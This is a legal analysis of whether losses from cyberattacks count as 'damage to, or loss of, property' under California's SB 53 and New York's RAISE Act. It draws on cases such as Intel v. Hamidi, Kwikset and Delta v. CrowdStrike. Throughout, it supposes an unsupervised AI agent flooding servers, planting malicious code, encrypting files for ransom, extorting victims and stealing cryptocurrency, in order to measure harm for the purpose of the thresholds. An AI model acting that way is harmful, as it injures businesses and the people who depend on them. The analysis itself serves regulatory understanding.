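California's leading case on interference with a working computer system is *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), which did not involve insurance. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, sent thousands of Intel employees six rounds of emails criticizing the company. Intel sued him for trespass to chattels, the civil wrong of interfering with someone's movable property. Hamidi won 4–3 in the California Supreme Court.

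The majority held that, without physical damage or dispossession, Intel had to show that Hamidi had impaired the condition, quality or value of its computers, or deprived it of their use for a substantial time. He had done neither, because the computers worked normally. Intel's employees had spent time reading the messages and its technicians trying to block them, but the majority did not consider that lost time an injury to the computers, just as an upsetting letter does not injure the mailbox.

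The judges in *Hamidi* distinguished cases where bulk email used so much of a system's capacity that it worked less well. A flood of traffic that stops a parcel company's servers for ten days is a much more serious form of the same interference. Under *Hamidi*, it would probably be an injury to property even if every file survived, so the case is stronger support for counting an outage than anything in the pandemic rulings.

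But *Hamidi* is about when an owner can sue, and an injury that justifies a lawsuit may be worth very little. The case also helps developers, because the court did not treat Intel's lost working time as a property injury merely because it involved computers. The dispute over the parcel company would then shift from whether there was harm to how much of it counts.

One possible measure is the cost of renting a substitute. If the company could have rented equivalent computing capacity for ten days for $15 million, it arguably lost $15 million worth of use. A supporter of the narrow reading could then accept that the outage harmed property and still exclude nearly all of the $1.1 billion. On the middle reading, the lost income would count as a consequence of the outage.

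The rental figure makes sense for a delivery van, because the owner can rent another the same morning and keep working. It is less convincing for the sorting system, because the company would have paid $15 million to avoid the outage but nobody could supply a substitute in time.

### Systems that the owner switches off

The precautionary shutdown is the weakest case for counting downtime, because the owner chose to shut down systems the attacker never touched. *Hamidi* somewhat supports the developer's argument that this downtime doesn't count. Intel reasonably tried to block an outsider's unwanted messages, but those efforts did not turn the outsider's conduct into an injury to Intel's computers.

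A 2010 California case that Guerrero describes went further. A medical provider had to switch off its MRI scanner so that workers could repair the roof, and the scanner would not start again. The court found no physical loss. It added that the scanner had not been damaged "in the ordinary meaning of the word", because no outside force had changed its condition. That reasoning does not depend entirely on the word "physical". The parcel company has a weaker case than the provider, because its sorting system works perfectly when someone turns it back on.

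Guerrero took a similar view of the physical barriers and other changes that businesses made during the pandemic. These measures reduced the danger people posed to one another but did not repair anything. Her court held that an insurer need not pay for such precautions unless there was an underlying covered loss.

The analysis changes if the intruder has already reached the systems. Guerrero accepted that a chemical or an odor can cause physical loss without structural damage if it is so persistent that the building becomes effectively unusable, but not if someone can easily clean it away. Hidden malicious code is a reasonable parallel. If an agent has planted it throughout the sorting software, the software is dangerous to run until somebody finds and removes the code. The software has also changed, which makes the damage easier to identify than that from a virus on a door handle.

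Owners often don't know which situation they are in when they disconnect their systems. Suppose the parcel company disconnects all 40 of its depots and later finds malicious code in three of them. If each depot earns the same amount, those three account for $82.5 million of the lost income, and the other 37 closed because of malicious code that never reached them.

The developer could dispute even the $82.5 million. Guerrero discusses a hotel that lost bookings during the pandemic and could not recover the loss from its insurer, because it would have lost the bookings even with no virus on the premises. The developer could likewise argue that the company would have closed all 40 depots once it found the agent in its email, even if the three infected depots had been clean. If so, the infection caused none of the lost income.

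The company could answer that a single intrusion caused everything, and that both AI laws refer to harm arising from an "incident", not from an individual infected machine. That is a good answer on the broad reading, but it is incomplete on the middle reading, which requires the lost income to follow from harm to property and not merely from the incident.

### Is expected income property in its own right?

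The company probably could not avoid these difficulties by arguing that its expected income is itself intangible property. Expected sales would probably fail the *Kremen* test for property, because no company controls whether anyone will buy from it. If they passed, it would not matter whether anyone had harmed the servers.

Contract rights are different because their owner already holds them. Suppose a retailer has agreed to use the parcel company for the next three years but may cancel if service stops for more than a week, and it cancels on the eighth day of the outage. The parcel company has lost a right it held before the attack, which is a loss of intangible property in a fairly ordinary sense.

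The amount would be smaller than the contract price. If the retailer would have paid $300 million for deliveries that cost $270 million to make, the contract was worth about $30 million to the company. The loss from missed sales in general is also smaller than the sales themselves, because a company that delivers nothing for ten days saves on fuel, and some customers will send their parcels the week after.

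Most contracts would add nothing to the total. If the retailer doesn't pay for the ten days without deliveries but doesn't cancel either, the company still has its contract. It hasn't lost a right to payment for those deliveries, because it would have gained that right only by making them. The retailer also still owes the money for last month's deliveries, though the company may need its billing system to collect it.

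This distinction can treat equal financial losses differently. An outage could cost two companies $50 million each, one because its customers used a cancellation clause and the other because its customers had no contracts and went elsewhere. Only the first company would have lost property. This result is odd but consistent with the rest of property law, which regularly protects an existing right more firmly than a good prospect.

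Guerrero summarizes a case that gives the developer some support. A Hollywood talent agency claimed more than $150 million in lost profits, commissions and business opportunities during the pandemic. The appeals court described the loss as "an interruption in business operations" rather than a physical deprivation of property. The agency's insurance policy required a physical loss, so the ruling doesn't decide whether a commission can be intangible property. But if expected income were property, it would be hard to explain why courts have spent so much effort looking for harm to the buildings and machines that produce it.

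### Laws that mention disruption by name

Other lawmakers have dealt with downtime more directly. The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require many companies to report attacks against them to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA estimates that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organizations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

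The duty is not yet in force. CISA published its proposal in April 2024, missed a statutory deadline in October 2025, and sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. According to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026), the rule was still pending on November 10, and only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA until it takes effect. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that it will take effect in early 2027.

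Companies would have 72 hours to report a "substantial" incident. As the National Law Review describes the test, an incident can qualify by causing either a significant operational disruption or a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems. The parcel company could therefore report its flooded servers without deciding whether anyone had damaged them or what the lost sales were worth.

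The European Union's AI Act also distinguishes disruption from harm to property. Its definition of a "serious incident" lists "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure separately from serious harm to property or the environment. If every outage counted as harm to property, the word "irreversible" would have little effect, because a serious but temporary outage would still qualify as serious harm to property.

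A developer could infer from these examples that downtime does not count toward the thresholds. Lawmakers elsewhere have mentioned downtime explicitly when they wanted to count it, and so have insurers, as in Merck's separate interruption clause. California and New York wrote a threshold for AI-enabled cyberattacks that mentions only property.

These differences in wording are weaker evidence than they first appear. Courts draw firmer conclusions from such differences when the same legislature wrote both texts, and neither California's legislature nor New York's wrote CIRCIA or the EU law. Lists of reportable events also tend to overlap. The flooded servers would be both an operational disruption and a loss of availability under CIRCIA, so a separate mention of disruption does not prove that the other items exclude it. The infrastructure item in the EU definition may be meant to protect people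 who depend on electricity or water, whether or not the utility has lost any property.

CIRCIA applies to victims, who know at once that their own business has stopped, whereas a frontier developer would have to estimate other companies' lost income, possibly within New York's 72-hour deadline. Legislators may have left downtime out because of that difficulty, or they may have used a general phrase without thinking about downtime.

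The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, is the most useful comparison because it defines the same two words. "Damage" means any impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information. "Loss" means a victim's reasonable costs, including revenue lost because of an interruption of service. Under that Act, therefore, flooding the parcel company's servers damages them, and the $1.1 billion in lost income is part of the company's loss.

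Supporters of the middle reading could say that this is what "damage" and "loss" mean when people discuss cyberattacks. But the federal definition of "loss" covers costs to a *victim*, whereas the AI laws refer to loss *of property*, so it can't simply replace the state wording. The federal definition of "damage" carries over more easily, because a system its owner can't use has something wrong with it, whereas a missed sale is only lost income.

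A California or New York court could reasonably accept that much and treat a long outage as damage to the system, even if no data changed. It would still need a reason to count the lost income. Congress included lost revenue only by writing a separate definition, rather than relying on the word "damage".

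## Do ransom payments, stolen money and clean-up costs count?

Stolen money is about as clear a "loss of property" as a cyberattack can cause, because the victim already had it, whereas a company in an outage mostly loses money it would have earned. In November 2026, for example, thieves took about €100 million from a French bank, according to Excélsior's *Octubre dispara 23% los ciberataques de ransomware* (2026). If an unsupervised AI agent had done it, the whole sum would count toward the property threshold under the narrow, middle and broad readings.

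### Stolen money and cryptocurrency

Cash and bank balances are plainly property under both laws. Cryptocurrency probably is too, because it seems to pass the three-part test from *Kremen*, the domain-name case. A holding is an exact amount, only someone with the right digital key can move it, and a buyer has a legitimate claim to exclusive control of it.

A bill in the New York State Senate would clarify that "property" in theft offenses includes virtual currency, according to BillTrack50, apparently because its sponsors saw some room for doubt. That doubt should matter little to the RAISE Act's property threshold, because the Act's own definition of property includes intangible property. The doubt could affect whether an AI agent's conduct would be theft if a human did it, but an agent that breaks into an exchange to take coins has also carried out a cyberattack, which the Act lists separately.

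Stolen money is easier to add up than lost data, but the total can depend on when the money is valued and whether recovered money counts. Suppose an agent drains $1.1 billion worth of coins from an exchange on a Friday, and by Monday the same coins would sell for $950 million. Damages for conversion are traditionally based on the property's value when it was taken, which puts the loss above the threshold. If police then recover coins worth $300 million at Friday's prices, the exchange has permanently lost only $800 million, and neither law specifies whether the recovered coins still count. If the exchange repays its customers from its own reserves, the loss moves from the customers to the exchange, so it should count only once.

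The equity exclusion would not help a developer whose model stole shares, because it covers a fall in the value of shares, not their theft.

### Ransom and the crime of extortion

A ransom is harder to classify because the victim sends the money. Both laws list extortion next to theft among the crimes that can make an incident catastrophic. In California and New York, extortion broadly means obtaining property from someone by threats. The ransom is the property obtained, like the cash taken in a theft.

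A developer could reply that the list describes what the model does, while the property threshold describes the harm that results. An agent that encrypts a company's files and demands payment has harmed property whether or not the ransom counts, so the mention of extortion would still have a purpose. But if an agent collected a billion dollars by threatening to publish stolen files, and damaged nothing, the payments would be the only obvious loss. It would be strange not to count them under a law that names extortion.

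Developers might also argue that a victim who chooses to pay has spent its money rather than lost it. An insurer made a similar argument in *G&G Oil Co. of Indiana v. Continental Western Insurance Co* (David, 2021). In November 2017, G&G Oil found that hackers had encrypted its hard drives. After consulting the FBI and other experts and negotiating with the hackers, it paid four bitcoins, worth nearly $35,000, to regain access to its systems. Its crime policy covered loss of money "resulting directly from the use of any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer". Continental refused the claim, arguing partly that G&G Oil had sent the bitcoin voluntarily.

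The Indiana Supreme Court rejected that reason. David wrote that the payment was voluntary only in the sense that the company made it consciously, and that it "more closely resembled one made under duress". G&G Oil's operations had stopped, and it would probably have lost more by refusing to pay. The court therefore held that the loss resulted directly from the use of a computer. But it sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the policy covered the loss. The policy's word "fraudulently" required the hackers to have used some kind of trick, and neither side had proved how they got in.

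This reasoning carries over to the AI laws fairly well, because they require only that the loss of property arise from the incident, which is a looser connection than "resulting directly". The court relied little on the usual presumption in favor of policyholders, because it used dictionary definitions of "directly" and did not find the word ambiguous. The unresolved question about trickery shouldn't matter, since the AI laws cover extortion and theft without requiring a trick. Even the trial judge who had ruled for the insurer thought G&G Oil's loss was the result of theft. But the policy covered money by name, so no court in the case had to decide whether a ransom is a loss of *property*.

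### When the victim gets its data back

A developer could also argue that a company that pays $5 million and gets its files back has received something for its money, and so may have made a purchase.

The California Supreme Court considered a comparable argument in *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (Werdegar, 2011). Kwikset had sold locksets labeled "Made in U.S.A." that contained screws or pins from Taiwan or were partly assembled in Mexico. Buyers sued under consumer laws that let private plaintiffs sue only if they have "lost money or property". An appeals court held that the buyers had lost neither, because they had received the locksets they paid for.

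The Supreme Court disagreed. Writing for the majority, Werdegar listed several ways to suffer the required loss, including having to enter into a costly transaction that would otherwise have been unnecessary. A ransomware victim who pays enters into such a transaction. Werdegar also cited an earlier case in which a lender repossessed a woman's car and obtained a payment from her through an unlawful debt demand. She classed the car as a loss of property and the payment as a loss of money. A ransom is also paid in response to an unlawful demand.

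That example also helps developers, because it puts money and property in separate categories, and California's legislature deleted the word "money" from the SB 53 threshold. But if money were not property, the threshold would exclude far more than ransom. An agent that emptied a thousand bank accounts would have caused no loss of property, even though the law lists theft and covers intangible property.

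A more serious limitation is that *Kwikset* decides only who may sue. A trifling loss is enough to sue, so the court did not need to calculate how much the buyers had lost. One common measure of damages for fraud in a sale is the value the buyer gave up minus the value the buyer received. Werdegar refused to use this measure to decide who may sue, but it could matter under a statute with a dollar threshold. A developer might use it to argue that the value of the recovered files should be subtracted from the ransom.

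The problem with that subtraction is that the victim already owned the files. If a thief sells your own painting back to you for $1 million, you are $1 million poorer than you were before the theft.

A ransom that buys a working decryption key can also count as a repair bill, because it is part of the cost of restoring the encrypted files. Adding the full value of the recovered files would then double-count the loss. Joe Hoosech of the cyber insurer Cowbell estimates in IT Brew's *What happens after a company pays a ransom?* that decryption tools fail to unlock all of the data in roughly a quarter of cases. Those victims have lost the ransom and some of their files, and both losses can count.

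The repair argument doesn't cover payments made only to keep stolen files private, which can count only as money lost to an extortionist. In June 2025, a small US county government paid about $1 million to a group called Kairos, which had copied more than 1.6 million of its files and threatened to publish them. Kairos had not encrypted anything, according to SC Media's *US government agency pays $1 million to data extortion group Kairos* (2026). Victims often pay for reasons other than recovering data. IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply* describes a report on more than 800 cyber incidents, in which 30 percent of ransomware victims with fully usable backups paid anyway.

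### Lawyers, letters, upgrades and fines

Counting ransom makes it harder for the narrow reading to exclude clean-up costs. A company that hires investigators and lawyers after an attack also ends up with less money, because of transactions it would not otherwise have needed. Werdegar treated "lost money or property" as roughly equivalent to economic injury, so a supporter of the broad reading could argue that every clean-up bill is lost property.

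The best reason to treat a ransom differently from a lawyer's fee is probably that an extortionist obtains the ransom by committing a crime that the statutes name, whereas a lawyer earns the fee. If a mugger takes $200 from you and you spend $20 on a taxi home, the mugger has cost you $220, but only the $200 is stolen property. The consumer laws in *Kwikset* also named money separately from property, so ordinary expenses fit within them more easily.

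If courts accept that distinction, the main costs of an attack would divide roughly as follows.

| Cost to the victim | Narrow reading | Middle reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen money or cryptocurrency | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Ransom | Probably counts | Probably counts | Counts |
| Finding and repairing altered files | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Investigating a break-in that harmed no property | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |
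| Lawyers and letters to affected people | Does not count | Counts if the cost follows from harm to property | Counts |
| Security better than the victim had before | Does not count | Probably does not count | Probably counts |
| Regulators' fines | Does not count | Probably does not count | Counts |

Suppose an agent corrupts part of a hospital group's patient database and copies the rest. The group spends $40 million finding and repairing the corrupted records, $25 million on lawyers and letters to patients, and $60 million on stronger security. A regulator then fines it $30 million for failing to protect the records. The narrow total includes only the $40 million for finding and repairing records, while the broad total includes all four amounts, or $155 million.

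The middle total depends partly on why the group wrote to its patients. If it had to warn them that their medical records might contain errors, the cost of writing results from the corruption, which is harm to property. If it also wrote, perhaps in the same letter, because a stranger now has their records, that cost results from the copying, which may not be a loss of property.

Investigators' fees are part of the cost of repair when an intruder has altered a database, because no one can repair it until they know which records are wrong. If the investigators find that the intruder changed nothing, their fees are not a repair cost. *Hamidi* supports leaving the fees out in that case, because the court did not count the time of Intel's technicians as an injury to its computers. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would include the fees in both cases, but its definition of "loss" is not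 limited to property.

The case for counting security upgrades is weak even on the middle reading, because the hospital group now has a better system than it had before the attack and might have bought one eventually anyway. Any spending that only replaces what the agent ruined belongs with the repair costs.

Fines are also hard to treat as a consequence of harm to property, because a regulator imposes them for the victim's own failings. Two hospitals could suffer identical attacks, and only the one with careless security would pay a fine. Fines may also come long after the attack, so a developer that had to count them might not know for years whether an incident had passed the threshold.

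### How much ransom it would take

The largest known ransom is $75 million, which is 7.5 percent of the threshold. The hackers who attacked the drug distributor Cencora received it in three Bitcoin payments in March 2024, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *Hackers Got Record Ransom of $75 Million for Cencora Breach* (Manson, 2024). Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, confirmed the amount, but Zscaler, the security firm that discovered the payment, has declined to name the victim, according to TechTarget.

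Most ransoms are much smaller. A 2026 survey by the security company Sophos found a median payment of $1.54 million among large organizations (Help Net Security, *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million*). In November 2026, Ukrainian prosecutors described an extortion network that had collected more than $40.5 million from at least 28 companies (UNN, *Ukraine and the FBI expose a hacker network extorting over $40 million*). The network's total is about 4 percent of the threshold.

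Even a full year of ransom payments worldwide may total less than the $1 billion threshold. Chainalysis traced about $820 million in payments in 2025 and expects the figure to reach about $900 million as it identifies more payments (The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*). Earlier years have been higher. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, FinCEN (2025), counted about $1.1 billion in payments reported to it for 2023, but these were spread across 1,512 incidents.

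An incident could pass $1 billion on ransom alone if one victim paid an unprecedented sum or a very large number of victims paid ordinary ones. Coveware, a firm that helps companies respond to ransomware, reported an average payment of about $1.88 million for the second quarter of 2026, with 19 percent of victims paying, according to ASCII.jp's *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026). At those rates, an agent would have to attack about 2,800 organizations to collect $1 billion. That average is unusually high because a few law firms paid very large sums. IDM gives an average of $296,000 and a payment rate of 24 percent for 2025, which would require about 14,000 victims.

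An attack on a shared supplier could reach many victims at once. Excélsior also reports that ransomware at IDC Frontier, a Japanese cloud provider, affected 495 companies and local governments in October 2026. If all of them had paid the average ransom reported by Coveware, the total would have been about $931 million, still below the threshold. If only 19 percent had paid, the total would have been about $177 million.

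Ransom payments would therefore rarely decide whether an encryption attack passes the threshold. If an agent encrypted the files of 2,800 organizations, more than 2,200 would refuse to pay and would have to restore their systems some other way, and those costs might reach a billion dollars before the ransom payments did. Ransom matters more when an agent only copies files and threatens to publish them, because on the narrow reading the payments may be the only loss that counts. But those victims pay less often, at a rate of 15 percent in Coveware's data.

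Cryptocurrency theft can pass $1 billion much more easily than ransom can, because the thief doesn't need to persuade anyone to pay. According to Garcia (2025), in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*, thieves stole more than $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, and roughly 59 percent of it went to North Korea. The total was about four times the ransom payments that Chainalysis traced that year. One theft, from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, took about $1.5 billion, or 20 times the largest known ransom. That alone exceeds the property threshold, but human hackers carried out the theft, so it would not have met the AI laws' other conditions.

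## Do losses further along the supply chain count?

People use the phrase "supply-chain attack" for two different situations. In one, malicious software spreads through a supplier into its customers' systems and ruins each customer's files, as NotPetya did through an accounting program. In the other, an attack stops a supplier and doesn't damage its customers' systems, but they can't buy, sell or fly until the supplier recovers.

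Suppose an unsupervised AI agent wipes the software that runs a container port, and the port closes for two weeks. The port spends $80 million restoring the software and loses $220 million in fees. Importers, trucking companies and factories waiting for parts lose another $850 million, although the agent never touched their computers or their cargo. The total is $80 million on the narrow reading, $300 million on the middle reading and $1.15 billion on the broad one.

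### When the customers' own systems are hit

If the agent instead reaches the port's customers hidden in a software update from the port and erases their files, those files count just as they would after a direct attack.

The shared route may also make it easier to add the customers' losses together. One poisoned update that reaches 300 companies looks more like a single incident than 300 separate break-ins do, even if each company suffers the same damage either way.

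Cloud computing makes the two situations harder to separate. If an AI agent encrypts a cloud provider's servers, and a law firm keeps its only case files there, the firm has lost the use of its own files stored on another company's machines. *Thyroff* supports counting that loss, since the insurance agent in that case could sue over records on computers he only leased. If the files are intact but the firm can't reach them for a day, the dispute, as with any other outage, is whether being shut out of undamaged property is a harm to it.

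The port's customers have a weaker case than the law firm, because they had no data there. Lawyers call losses like theirs *pure economic loss*, meaning financial loss to someone whose own person and property were unharmed. American courts generally don't let people recover it from a careless stranger.

### The charterers of the *Bjornefjord*

The U.S. Supreme Court decided a leading case on this question, *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint*, in 1927. Charterers had hired a steamship under a contract that required its owners to dock it at least every six months. The charterers paid nothing until the ship was ready for service again. During one of these stops, the dry dock company carelessly damaged the propeller, and replacing it delayed the ship for two weeks. The company settled with the owners. The charterers then sued the company for their lost use of the ship and won in both lower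 courts.

Justice Holmes reversed. The propeller belonged to the owners, and the charterers suffered a loss only because they had a contract with the owners. The dock apparently didn't know about that contract when it damaged the propeller. Holmes wrote that "the law does not spread its protection so far." He also rejected the trial court's theory that the charterers had a "property right" in the ship, which the owners still possessed.

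That last point matters for the AI laws because many companies depend on systems they don't own. A retailer that runs its website on a cloud provider's servers is in a similar position to the charterers. It could argue that its contract with the provider is intangible property, and that a two-day outage took away two days of service. But those two days may be worth only a few thousand dollars, which the provider might refund, while the retailer's missed sales could be worth millions. The charterers weren't paying for the ship during the delay either, and were suing for what its use would have been worth to them above the price of hiring it.

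### An office tower and a gas leak

New York's Court of Appeals applied similar reasoning in *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods, Inc. v. Finlandia Center, Inc.* (Kaye, 2001). In December 1997, part of a 39-story office tower in midtown Manhattan collapsed, and the surrounding streets were closed for weeks. Local businesses sued for the income they lost because customers couldn't reach them. The court limited the defendants' duty to people who had suffered personal injury or property damage. It admitted that this line was somewhat arbitrary but saw no better way to limit the number of claims.

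New York courts apply this limit even when only one company claims losses. In *1992 Third Realty LLC v Third Ave NY Realty LLC* (Moulton, 2026), a developer claimed at least $16 million for delays after the city halted its excavation because the building next door was moving. The developer blamed the neighbor, saying the building was badly built and maintained. The court held that the neighbor had no duty to protect the excavation from delay, and that such a duty would not have covered purely economic losses anyway.

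Moulton distinguished an earlier case in which excavation made a building shift and tilt, destroying the business of a company that leased space there. That company could recover because its losses were tied to damage to the building. A cloud customer isn't closely comparable to this tenant, although it might argue that it resembles the tenant more than it resembles the *Bjornefjord*'s charterers. The tenant relied on a building code that makes excavators responsible for neighboring structures. A lease also normally gives a tenant a property interest in the premises, while a cloud customer usually has only a promise of service.

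California's leading case involved a much larger group of victims. In October 2015, an underground storage facility near Porter Ranch, a Los Angeles neighborhood of about 30,000 people, began leaking natural gas. The leak lasted four months, and about 15,000 people moved out. Businesses that lost their customers, including a martial arts center and a family day care, sued the gas company. None of the named plaintiffs alleged personal injury or property damage. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (Cuéllar 2019), a unanimous California Supreme Court ruled against them.

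His main concern was that he could find no sensible limit on liability. The businesses proposed a limit of five miles from the leak, but he saw no reason to compensate a shop 4.9 miles away and refuse one at 5.1 miles. A supplier ten miles away might depend on Porter Ranch for its income, and employees who lived farther away might have lost wages. There was no obvious end date either, since the businesses said their customers had never fully come back.

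Cuéllar also worried that liability on this scale would be out of proportion to a defendant's fault and could discourage useful activities. He drew on an earlier federal case about a chemical spill, in which the court reasoned that a local business can estimate its own possible losses and insure against them fairly cheaply. An insurer would find it much harder to price cover for all the losses an accident might cause an unknown number of strangers.

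Courts have made exceptions. California had previously let a restaurant recover income it lost because a contractor was late in renovating its premises. The landlord had hired the contractor, but the court allowed the claim because the work was meant to benefit the restaurant. New Jersey went further and let an airline sue over income it lost when a railroad fire closed its terminal for 12 hours, but most other courts have not followed it. Cuéllar conceded that refusing recovery could be unfair and called it "only the least-worst rule out there".

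In a footnote, Cuéllar left open whether the same line-drawing problems arise in cyberspace. Drawing lines may be easier there in one respect, because a cloud provider has a list of its customers, so no geographic boundary is needed. But the list covers only direct customers, and their own customers are as hard to identify as the suppliers and employees that concerned him.

### From who may sue to how much was lost

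These cases decide who can sue a careless defendant. The AI laws only measure the size of a harm and don't make the developer pay for it, so the fear of crushing liability matters little here. If the port attack were reportable, reporting it would be about the same burden for the developer whether the total was $1.15 billion or $5 billion.

Cuéllar also accepted that the Porter Ranch businesses had suffered. He pointed out that where lawsuits leave gaps, regulation can deter harm and the legislature can act. A supporter of the broad reading could say that SB 53 is this kind of regulation, so a limit on lawsuits is no reason to read the statute narrowly.

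The terms the courts used help developers more than the courts' policy concerns do. In the Manhattan and Porter Ranch cases, the highest courts of the two states treated lost income as distinct from property damage, and the businesses lost because they had suffered only lost income. The legislatures later chose the words "damage to, or loss of, property" against that background.

The match isn't perfect, because Cuéllar's definition of purely economic loss contrasts it with *physical* injury to property. Someone whose cryptocurrency is stolen might have only an economic loss under that definition, whereas the AI laws cover intangible property. But most of the port's customers have lost sales or paid more to move their goods another way, and neither is a loss of intangible property.

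A California oil-spill law, which Cuéllar cites, gives developers another argument. It lets people who earn at least 25 percent of their income from activities that use natural resources recover for "loss of profits or impairment of earning capacity". The California Legislature enacted both this law and SB 53, so the comparison is stronger than one with a federal or European law. When the Legislature wanted to cover the lost profits of people whose own property was unharmed, it named those profits and limited who could claim them. This doesn't settle the matter, because a law that awards compensation needs more precise wording than a reporting threshold, but it makes it harder to read the word "property" as covering every lost profit.

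### Insurance for a supplier's failure

Companies can insure against some of these losses. Contingent business interruption insurance is traditionally an extension of a property policy. If a fire destroys a seat maker's factory, the policy can cover the income a car plant loses while waiting for seats.

This version normally requires physical damage at the supplier, of a kind the policy would cover if it happened on the policyholder's own premises. Without that requirement, a property insurer would be covering losses from strikes, bankruptcies and late deliveries at companies it may never have inspected. So if a hack stops the seat maker without physically damaging anything, the car plant may have no claim. Cuéllar noted that many business interruption policies might not have covered the Porter Ranch losses either.

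Cyber policies may cover an outage at a technology supplier even without physical damage, though the terms vary. Insurers tend to limit this cover in other ways, such as a lower maximum payment, a list of named suppliers, or a waiting period. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* mentions a 15-hour outage at Amazon Web Services in October 2025. A policy that paid only for losses after the first 12 hours would have covered the last three.

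The traditional version could support a wider form of the middle reading, because it treats the car plant's lost income as a consequence of damage to the seat maker's property. By the same logic, the importers' $850 million in losses follows from the damage to the port's software, just as the port's own lost fees do. Neither AI law expressly limits the count to the owner's losses.

The best reply is that the middle reading counts lost income only because an owner who can't use its property has lost some of the property's value. The importers benefited from the port's software, as the shops in midtown Manhattan benefited from open streets, but they never owned it, so the value it lost wasn't theirs.

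### Delta v. CrowdStrike

The best-known recent lawsuit over a supplier's failure arose from a mistake rather than an attack. On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent customers a flawed update to its Falcon software, which crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights and said it had lost about $500 million, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026).

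Delta sued in a Georgia state court that October. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Delta's claims included breach of contract, gross negligence, and deceptive and unfair business practices; it sought compensation, litigation expenses and punitive damages. CrowdStrike relied on the companies' 2022 contract, which limits liability and excludes "indirect, incidental, punitive, or consequential damages". CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that the limit could keep any payment in the single-digit millions.

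CrowdStrike also invoked Georgia's economic loss rule. The version at issue applies between companies that have a contract, and stops one from suing the other for negligence to recover losses that the contract was supposed to govern. The rule in *Robins* and the gas leak case has a similar name, but it protects defendants from claims by strangers.

In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe refused to set the rule aside, reasoning that two "successful, sophisticated business entities" could have written their contract to avoid it (quoted in Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*). But she let Delta try to prove gross negligence and computer trespass, which means unauthorized interference with its computers.

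CrowdStrike said the judge let the gross negligence claim proceed because Delta had alleged a "confidential relationship" between the companies, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*. CrowdStrike added that courts rarely find such a relationship in ordinary business deals, and that the judge had applied the lenient standard used at this early stage of a case.

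News reports disagreed about who had won. Transportation Today said the judge had dismantled most of the lawsuit, while Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) said Delta could pursue much of it. More importantly, the surviving negligence claim could let Delta get around the contract's limit. The ruling establishes only what Delta may try to prove, and the case was still pending in January 2026.

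The lawsuit is an indirect guide to whether supply-chain losses count under the AI laws, because the update crashed Delta's own computers. Delta had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*. If an unsupervised AI agent had sent out the same update as an attack, the cost of those resets would count on the narrow reading, provided that crashing a server damages it. Under the middle reading, Delta's lost fares would count too.

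The contract wouldn't affect that total, because a limit on liability caps what CrowdStrike has to pay, not what Delta lost. A developer therefore couldn't treat a $500 million harm as a $5 million one just because the victim had signed a contract with a low limit.

Delta's passengers are more like the port's customers, since the update didn't touch anything they owned. Some of them sued CrowdStrike too. A federal judge, Robert Pitman, dismissed their case in June 2025 because he found that the federal Airline Deregulation Act overrode their claims, and they appealed. His ruling doesn't show whether a missed vacation is a property loss. Delta spent millions on compensation and hotels for stranded passengers, so a total on the broad reading would need to count those costs only once, as either Delta's loss or the passengers' loss.

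Shareholders also sued after CrowdStrike's market value fell by $25 billion in 11 days. Judge Pitman dismissed their complaint in January 2026. The AI laws exclude losses in equity value, so that $25 billion would not count toward their thresholds under any reading.

### Tracing losses from one company to the next

The three readings treat the main losses in a supply chain as follows.

| Loss | Narrow reading | Middle reading | Broad reading |
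|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier restores its damaged systems | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Supplier loses income while it does so | Does not count | Counts | Counts |
| Malware from the supplier ruins a customer's own data | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| That customer loses income while it restores the data | Does not count | Counts | Counts |
| A customer with unharmed systems and data loses income because the supplier is down | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |
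| That customer's own customers and suppliers lose income | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |

The broad reading gives no clear point at which to stop counting losses. The port's closure delays a shipment of motors, so a washing machine factory stops for a week. Its workers lose overtime pay, and the café across the road sells fewer lunches. To count these losses, the developer would have to learn about them from companies it has never dealt with, and in New York it would have 72 hours to report. It would also have to separate losses the closure caused from those that would have happened anyway, such as lunches the café didn't sell because of bad weather.

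The developer wouldn't always need to trace every loss. If the port and its largest customers had already lost $3 billion, it could report without asking about the café. The difficulty arises when, as in the port example, the direct losses are well below the threshold and the total passes it only because of many smaller losses elsewhere.

Adding up lost sales would also count the same money more than once. Suppose a toy stuck at the port would have been sold by its maker to a wholesaler for $40, by the wholesaler to a shop for $60, and by the shop to a customer for $100. The three companies' lost sales total $200, although the customer would have paid only $100. Anyone using the broad reading would need to count only what each company added to the price: $40, $20 and $40.

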